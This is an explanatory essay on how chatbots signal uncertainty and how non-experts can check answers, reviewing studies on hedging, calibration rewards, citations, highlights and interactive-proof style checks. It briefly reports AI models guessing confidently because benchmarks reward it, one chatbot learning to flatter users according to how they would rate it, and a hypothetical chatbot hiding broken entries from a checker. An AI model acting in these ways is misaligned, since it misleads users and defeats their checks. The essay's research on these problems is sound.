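Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and warns the user on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. An answer with a warning is then wrong 40% of the time, and one without is wrong about 5% of the time. If acting on a wrong answer costs £400, and a second opinion costs £40 and catches every error, a user who pays for a second opinion only after a warning loses £22 per question on average. A user who always pays for one, or never does, loses £40.

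To provide this benefit, a chatbot needs discrimination as well as calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines discrimination as the ability to tell which particular answers are wrong. A chatbot that says "90% sure" about every answer is perfectly calibrated if 90% of them are right, but the user can't tell which ones to doubt. A common measure of discrimination is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The paper cites an average of 79% across 30 combinations of models and tasks for a method based on how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning.

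### How people read hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people in the US. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023. Four of the eight answers were right. In one of these groups, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), and in another, half opened with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but...").

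| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. But the two wordings didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear" is weaker than it looks in the table.

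Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue that an answer was wrong. Hedges seem to have helped anyway by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. An uninformative warning can therefore help people who trust a system too much, at least when the system is wrong half the time and the people can search.

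The same warning could do harm if the system were more accurate. Impersonal hedges raised participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. First-person hedges raised it by about 8 points and lowered it by about 3. If these effects held, randomly placed impersonal hedges would lower accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, and first-person hedges would do so above about 74%. These thresholds are rough, and people might react differently to a better system. Still, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time probably needs to hedge selectively, on the answers more likely to be wrong.

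Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid hedging. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges).

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. For GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, they compared the probability that the model assigned to its answer with the probability that people gave it after reading the model's explanation. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities favoured the right one 75–78% of the time. Readers' estimates did so only 59–60% of the time, so the explanations left out most of the information in the models' probabilities.

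In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers' confidence was lowest for answers with the phrase "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's own probability, readers' confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy and they were better at spotting wrong answers. But no participant had used a system whose phrases consistently matched its probabilities. Over months of use, people might learn to rely on such a system's hedges or stop noticing them.

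Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions, because they usually had nothing better to replace a doubtful answer with. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In the £40 example, the signal is valuable only because the user can buy a second opinion.

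People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers than people who didn't. But these were self-ratings, and most participants had no special expertise. A better test of whether expertise helps would show pharmacists and lay users the same hedged answers about medicines.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of development. A model first learns language from text in which many facts appear only once and follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to say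 "I don't know", but developers want high scores on standard tests, and most of these tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets eight of them right. If only right answers earn points, the model that abstains scores 60 and the one that guesses scores 68.

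Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

t ÷ (1 − t)

points. At a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so the honest model still scores 60 but the guesser scores 68 − 32 × 9, or −220. This penalty fits the user in the £40 example exactly. Compared with getting a second opinion, acting on a right answer saves them £40 and acting on a wrong one costs an extra £360, which is nine times as much.

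Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty for wrong answers to real harm, because the penalty would vary with the problem and the user. Stating a confidence threshold avoids this problem, because one model can then do best at every threshold. In principle, users could also state their own threshold, for example by asking for an answer only if the chatbot is more than 90% sure. The birthday example shows that users can't rely on this until training has taught the model to follow such instructions.

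The argument explains why models are rewarded for guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from tests rather than from user ratings, which can also favour a confident guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that the problem persisted even in the best models. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, a record at the time. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a confident wrong one nearly nine times in ten. On that basis, it would have answered about 38 of every 100 questions wrongly and declined about five, so around 40% of the answers it gave were wrong. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the error rate on everyday questions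 is probably much lower. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* found that most leading models rarely decline to answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence and score the statement along with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

r − (s − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

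p² − (s − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, p, so the model scores highest on average by being honest. If p is 70%, the model scores an average of 0.49 by saying "70%", 0.43 by saying "95%" and 0.40 by saying "100%". The first term grows with p, so the model also scores higher by finding the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer. When the model was rewarded only for right answers, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was about the same (62% against 63%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points with the ordinary reward and 21 with the new one. That is a large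 improvement, but a gap of 21 points is still too big for someone who will only rely on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, since answers the model says it is 90% sure of might be right only 69% of the time.

If the developer doubles the penalty for misstated confidence, the model does better by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. An honest answer with probability p of being right earns p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that a small model did learn to give up in this way. On the hardest questions with missing paragraphs, it got 10% right, compared with 21% when trained for right answers alone.

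Some of the model's replies were "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues count such a reply as wrong, but for someone who can't check, it is better than a confident guess. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, however, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero, even on the easier problems, which it would otherwise have answered correctly about half the time, so users would have lost many good answers along with the bad ones.

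Tan and colleagues also prove that well-designed rewards of this kind are equivalent to Kalai's scoring rule averaged over many thresholds. Damani and colleagues' reward gives each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count most. Another reward weights all thresholds equally, which penalizes extreme overconfidence much more. When a model is wrong, stating 99% confidence instead of 90% lowers its score by another 2.2 points under equal weighting, compared with 0.17 under Damani and colleagues' reward.

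Equal weighting should suit people with a lot to lose, who need a model to be especially careful about expressing high confidence. It hardly affected accuracy on three of the four question sets Tan and colleagues used to train their smallest model. On the easier of the difficult mathematics problems, though, accuracy was 33%, compared with 53% for the model trained only to be right. Whether larger models would avoid this trade-off is unclear.

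### Calibrating the reader

A single percentage is awkward for a long answer in which some statements are much more certain than others. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as calibrated for a reader if its text leads that reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Researchers had Meta's Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same subject. A stronger model then combined these into one paragraph that stated how confident to be in each claim, based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band as the answer to a music question and 5% named another, the summary would express high confidence in the first and mention the second as a possibility. Training on these summaries taught Llama to express different degrees of doubt about different claims.

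The next stage of training rewarded Llama for its effect on a simulated reader. Llama wrote a paragraph about a trivia question, and the simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. Suppose the paragraph discusses two possible diagnoses and, given the evidence, the first is right 60% of the time. If the text leads the reader to put 60% on the first and 40% on the second, the average reward is −0.67. If it leads the reader to put 95% on the first and 5% on the second, the average drops to −1.23, because the reward is very low whenever the second is right.

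When Band and colleagues tested a model trained to express its uncertainty, human readers' forecasts were much better calibrated than with a version of Llama trained only to be factual, and at least as accurate. Simulated readers showed similar gains on scientific and biomedical questions, although all the training questions were trivia. The researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer, which makes the results especially relevant to people who can't check.

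The trained model also wrote accurate biographies more often, but partly by making vaguer claims. "He worked for several racing teams" is more likely to be true than a list of names and dates. A vague answer may be accurate but useless to someone who needs to know the maximum dose of a medicine.

Tan and colleagues describe a later method, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which the model attaches a confidence score to each sentence and is rewarded according to whether that sentence is judged true. In an answer about ramipril, the model could then give a high score to the sentence saying that the drug lowers blood pressure and a low score to the one about how it interacts with potassium. Both methods need training questions with known answers.

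### What the companies ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that the first version of OpenAI's document listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and left more to the model's judgment. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

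The phrase "neither more nor less" rules out blanket warnings, since a hedge on an answer that is almost certainly right understates the model's confidence. An instruction to express uncertainty doesn't clearly rule out such warnings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims, alongside helping users and preventing serious harm. A warning on every answer might protect the company legally without helping anyone decide what to do. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment suspected this kind of motive, and one thought the AI hedged "to absolve it of responsibility".

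These general rules also don't specify which words to use for each level of confidence. A chatbot could follow either company's rule and still use "probably" for both 70% and 95% confidence.

### One standard or several

Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a reader, which is a reason to adapt the signal to the user. A pharmacist who reads that ramipril "may raise potassium" knows that this can be dangerous, while a lay user might think extra potassium sounds healthy. The chatbot may need to use different words for each of them to convey the same risk.

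The probability that an answer is right doesn't depend on who reads it. A chatbot that adjusted its stated confidence to each user would have to guess who was asking, and some users pose as clinicians. Training on user ratings could also teach it to sound most confident with the people least able to notice its mistakes. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to treat users differently according to how they would rate it.

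A model should give every user the same probability and adapt the explanation and the suggested next step. Suppose an answer is 85% likely to be right and acting on a wrong one would cost £400. Acting without checking then has an expected loss of £60, so a user who can ring a pharmacist for £5 worth of time or get a second opinion for £40 should do so. A user whose only option is a £150 private appointment should act alone, because the appointment would be worth its price only if the answer were less than 62.5% likely to be right. "Ask a professional" would be bad advice for that user, but the 85% figure is useful to all three.

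Kim and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misread numerical uncertainty, and that people tend to prefer words. A chatbot could use a few fixed phrases and say what each one means, for example "I'm fairly sure, which means I'm right about eight times in ten". Coloured highlights or accuracy labels could carry the same information. In any format, the categories near the top of the scale need to be narrow enough for someone who relies only on answers at least 90% likely to be right to tell which ones qualify.

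Hedging can do the most harm to people who have no professional to consult. Suppose a wrong answer costs £400, the model's answer is 70% likely to be right, and the user's own guess would be right half the time. Following the answer then costs £120 on average and guessing costs £200, so a hedge that makes the user ignore the answer and guess loses them £80 on average. The 90% threshold doesn't apply to these users because they can't buy a second opinion.

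Refusing to answer has a similar drawback. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that models can avoid hallucinations by declining to answer when uncertain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* describes a case in which a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce the error rate among the answers it still gives to 5%.

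Out of 100 questions, the cautious model would answer about 39 and get 37 right. If users guessed the other 61 and were right half the time, they would have about 68 right answers, compared with 75 if the model had answered everything. People who could take those 61 questions to a pharmacist would do much better with the cautious model.

Band and colleagues also object to refusals, because a user who gets no answer doesn't learn which possibilities are plausible. For someone with no one else to ask, a chatbot could give its best answer, state its confidence and explain which mistake would be worse. If it is only 70% sure that ramipril and an over-the-counter potassium supplement are safe together, it could say so and suggest leaving out the supplement until the user can ask someone. The same advice could be dangerous if a doctor had prescribed the potassium, so the chatbot would first need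 to ask whether one had.

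## Tools that help non-experts check

A chatbot that says it is only 70% sure of an answer gives the user a reason to check it but no way to do so. Developers have therefore added verification aids such as links to sources, coloured highlights and fact-checking buttons. An aid is useful if people use it, accept fewer wrong answers because of it, and still accept the right ones. The last condition matters because, as in the tax example, a user who becomes slightly too suspicious can reject more right answers than wrong ones.

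### Sources and explanations

Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked. As Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability*, an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. "Brazil has 213 million of South America's 440 million people" is a helpful explanation because anyone can look up the two numbers and divide. "Ramipril has no effect on potassium" doesn't make an answer easier for a lay user to check, though it may still make the answer more convincing.

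Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources on 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight two-option questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had got right. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

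| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. When answers had no explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six. When answers had an explanation, adding sources changed agreement in the same directions, but by less.

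The best combination depends on how often the chatbot is right. If people reacted in the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 74% of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. They would get 90% right by accepting every answer, but they would need to know how accurate the chatbot was. Sources alone would be the best choice only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

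Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 24% of the time if they had ignored the links and only 37% of the time if they had opened one, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Sources also made people more confident, even when the AI was wrong.

Some of the explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may have differed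 from the rest in other ways.

Contradictions can alert lay users to a chatbot's errors because noticing them may not require knowledge of the subject. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. But a wrong answer about a drug such as ramipril can be consistent. If a developer trained a chatbot to contradict itself less without making it more accurate, lay users would lose one of the few warning signs they can recognize.

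Links can also reassure people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though some may have checked because they already had doubts. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, cite an estimate that about 25% of ChatGPT's citations don't support the answer.

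Sources don't seem to encourage checking either. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI-written answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Disclaimers and cited sources didn't make people more likely to choose an answer to verify, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People tended to choose answers they already doubted. The study measured stated intentions, and people may check even less when checking takes effort.

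Users can reasonably check less when an answer cites a good source, as long as the source supports the answer. If they get only a link, they have to open it to find out whether it does. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, people preferred designs that quoted the relevant passage, because they could see which part of the answer came from the source. For the ramipril question, a quoted warning from the patient leaflet would help a lay user more than links to three pharmacology papers. The user would still need to check the quote against the leaflet now and then, since a chatbot can misquote.

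### Highlights and confidence labels

Highlighting can show people which part of an answer to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first measured how much people need such help. They asked 90 people to choose between two cars for a delivery business by picking the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022.

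On the first four pairs of cars, the two groups were about equally accurate, but people with the AI tool took about half as long (1.6 minutes against 3.4). The researchers chose the fifth pair because the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of the search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI users. The AI users nevertheless rated their tool as just as reliable.

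Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question about the last pair, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong answer and followed it. The 11 who asked four or more questions, presumably one for each measurement, all got accurate figures and chose correctly. Splitting the question into simple parts therefore worked well here, but nobody did it in response to an error. People who got a wrong answer never asked again about that car or measurement.

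The second experiment gave 120 people a similar tool based on the older GPT-3. For some, it marked a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less when writing it. Others also saw the remaining measurements marked in green, and a third group saw no highlights. On the pair with errors, 26% of people without highlights chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easy pairs was about the same in all three groups.

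The highlights worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw highlights and began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second pair, where the answer was reliable, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it wasn't. A good aid should prompt more questions when the answer is unreliable, as the highlights did here. People's ratings of the tool didn't clearly fall, so the developer lost little goodwill.

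But Spatharioti and colleagues had arranged nearly ideal conditions by giving the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair. Red marks therefore tended to fall on real errors, and asking again produced the right figures. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw highlights chose the wrong car. A real chatbot will mark some correct statements in red and leave some errors unmarked, and if it has learned something false about ramipril, it may repeat the error when asked again. *When Should I Trust This?* cites an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

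Labels that apply to a whole answer seem to help less. For *When Should I Trust This?*, researchers at Meta and the University of Copenhagen interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users and ran an experiment with 5,151 more. In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health, 77% about legal matters and 59% about everyday questions such as recipes. Fourteen of the 1,000 said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did. To verify answers, respondents mostly looked things up online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

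In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure medicine. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The researchers compared five designs with a plain answer:

- the words "high confidence" or "low confidence" under the answer
- the same words in a more prominent bubble
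- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants gave answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 when they were labeled high-confidence and 3.62 when they were labeled low-confidence. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The labels therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. The high-confidence label raised ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Participants couldn't look anything up, so the experiment shows how labels change first impressions but not whether they prompt people to check.

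Interviewees also disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, which would make any further check seem pointless. A short definition beside the percentage would be an easy improvement, though the study didn't test one.

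When the researchers revealed that an answer was wrong, trust fell more if the answer had a high-confidence label. This gives companies a reason to make their labels accurate, but only for questions where users eventually learn the right answer.

### A button for checking

A chatbot can offer to test its own answer against evidence instead of leaving people to follow links. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied this with 477 people who thought they were trying a new health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors, a button they could click to verify the answer, a button they had to click before going on, or none of these.

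Nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the choice, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State, where the research began (McVerry, 2026). Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the warning icon alone did not lower it. People who verified were also less likely to accept the false claims. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, but that can't explain an effect among people who had no choice.

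In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened links about a quarter of the time, so nearly half is a high rate of use. But participants here chose one prompt and had one answer to check, and some of the claims were absurd. Someone who asks ten questions about a tenancy dispute would probably click less often.

Suppose half of users click the check button and the check catches every error, while the other half notice one error in five unaided. Together they catch 60% of errors, up from 20% without the button. In the approval example, chatbots no longer earned more approval by guessing than by being cautious once users caught about 57% of errors. A very good button could therefore make users' ratings a better training signal, provided people click before they rate.

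Making the button compulsory ensures that people use it, but delays every answer, including ones that nobody needs to check. A developer could require it only when the stakes are high and the model's confidence is low. The assistant in the experiment never gave a right answer, so a check that lowered trust in everything would have produced the same results. To rule this out, researchers would need to give some participants true claims and count how many they still believed after clicking.

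### A chatbot as the checker

Many verification buttons would need an AI system behind them, and people already ask chatbots whether things they have read elsewhere are true. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of such conversations in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. In three sessions two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed each with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

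The chatbot, which could search the web, raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. But when people judged new items alone right afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this drop came from people mistaking fake items for real ones. About a quarter of participants came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes.

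It is less clear that people lost a skill. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower by week four, but this could be chance. They may also have been tired after a long session, or have tried less hard once they were used to help. Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so they couldn't separate these explanations. If relying on the chatbot caused the drop, it matters most for people who sometimes have to judge without one.

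Danry told MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, that chatbots that "tell" people the answer are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" questions to help people reach it are better at getting them to learn. The chatbot in the study had instructions to persuade, but it asked more guiding questions in some conversations than in others. People who got more of these questions later did somewhat better on fake items by themselves (a correlation of .29), though not while they were using the chatbot.

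This is weak evidence that asking helps. Rani and colleagues looked at 21 conversational strategies, and the correlation only just reached statistical significance, as about one in 20 such tests would by chance. People also tended to do worse on their own after the chatbot had asked how confident they were (a correlation of −.42). An experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot that tells or one that asks would be more informative.

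Asking users questions also works only if they have something to reason with. They can answer "Do the shadows in this photo look right?" by looking at the photo, but a lay user asked "How do you think ramipril affects the kidneys?" would probably have to guess. A better question would be "What does the leaflet say about potassium?" The user would learn a way of checking that they can repeat with other medicines, even if they learn no pharmacology.

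The 21-point gain depends on the checker being right. The researchers removed six of the original 55 news items because the chatbot misjudged them. People who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and they might have been nearly as willing to give up a right answer if the chatbot had argued against it. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* reports on an experiment that did not exclude misjudged items, in which AI fact-checks sometimes made people trust true headlines less and believe dubious ones more.

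As with Goldman's experts, a second model adds little if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose two chatbots each get ten of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and a user looks further only when they disagree. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 18 questions and both be wrong on about one, which the user will miss. If they share six errors, they will disagree on only eight questions, and the user will miss six errors. The user cannot tell which situation they are in, because agreement looks the same in both.

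Checking an answer with a second chatbot may still be better than not checking it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, though perhaps for other reasons. But in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), one model questioned another about difficult exam questions, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. The paper also cites research in which models judging answers favoured long ones and their own. A checker that has to quote an official source is safer, because the source doesn't share the first chatbot's errors and the user can read it.

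### Checks that need no expertise

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way for people to test a chatbot's claim without understanding how the chatbot reached it or trusting its explanation. They borrow from interactive proofs, a computer science method in which a weak checker tests a claim from a much more powerful party. The checker asks questions that the other party can't predict, and a false claim has a known chance of failing each one.

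One example is a conference schedule that a chatbot says has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet. Each speaker and room must be free at the listed time, and two sessions that share a speaker or room must not overlap. The organiser then draws one requirement at random, asks the chatbot to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee is giving a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15, the entries overlap even if the chatbot says they don't.

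With J requirements, a schedule that breaks at least one of them fails a random check with probability at least 1/J. If the organiser makes k independent draws, the chance of catching a single broken requirement is

1 − (1 − 1/J)^k

If the schedule breaks one requirement and J = 20, each check has a 5% chance of catching it. The table also covers a schedule that breaks four of the 20 requirements.

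| Random checks | One requirement broken | Four requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 45 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Forty-five checks are more than a list of 20 needs, because independent draws often pick the same requirement twice. An organiser who crossed off each requirement after checking it would catch every conflict in 20 checks. Checking everything is better for a short list in which one mistake matters. Random checks save effort when the list is long and a bad answer would contain many errors. If 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of finding an error, but if only one entry is wrong, they will almost certainly miss it.

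The guarantee depends on who writes the list and who draws entries from it. If the chatbot wrote the list, it could leave out the requirement it had broken, and if it chose which entries to show, it could show only good ones. The organiser can also ask about anything that looks suspicious, but these follow-up questions don't carry the same guarantee because the chatbot's replies may steer them. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest mixing follow-up questions with random checks. If half of the checks are random, each check still has at least a 1 in 40 chance of catching a broken requirement.

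Their mathematics also accounts for human mistakes, which can hide a real conflict or make a good schedule look bad. If the organiser gets 1% of comparisons wrong, the number of checks needed for a 90% chance of catching a conflict rises only from 45 to 46. But if those mistakes always make good entries look like conflicts, a faultless schedule will pass all 46 checks only 63% of the time. Comparing the entries again before rejecting the schedule would prevent most of these false alarms.

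Some claims allow much stronger checks. To test whether one large table of numbers is the product of two others, a computer can multiply the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones, then multiply the second table by the same list and the first table by the result, and compare the two answers. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so five tests, each with a new random list, will miss it at most about 3% of the time. Few everyday claims can be checked this way.

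The method suits everyday answers that a person can split into small claims and compare with records they trust. A user could check a chatbot's household budget against bank statements, a travel plan against timetables, a summary of debts against the lenders' letters, or the quotations in an essay against the originals. These checks take time but no expertise, and a user who can tolerate a few isolated errors can save time by checking only a random sample of the claims.

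Some medical questions can be checked this way too. The claim that none of a patient's ten medicines interact covers 45 pairs, and a lay user could look up each pair in an official reference. But a single dangerous pair can cause harm, so the user should have all 45 checked, most easily by a pharmacist. The question about ramipril and potassium concerns only one pair, so there is nothing to sample, and a lay user only needs to know that the leaflet answers it.

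Legal and medical arguments are harder to split up. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. For example, a tenant can confirm that a chatbot has quoted a clause correctly but may not be able to tell whether the clause applies to their case.

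The tests by Zhang and colleagues used only models, with no human checkers, so it isn't known how many people would bother to draw up a list and work through it. A chatbot could suggest a list for the user to correct, and a separate, ordinary program could make the random draws and display each record beside the claim. Researchers could then plant errors in budgets or travel plans and compare this tool with plain links, counting how many people used each and how many right and wrong entries they accepted.
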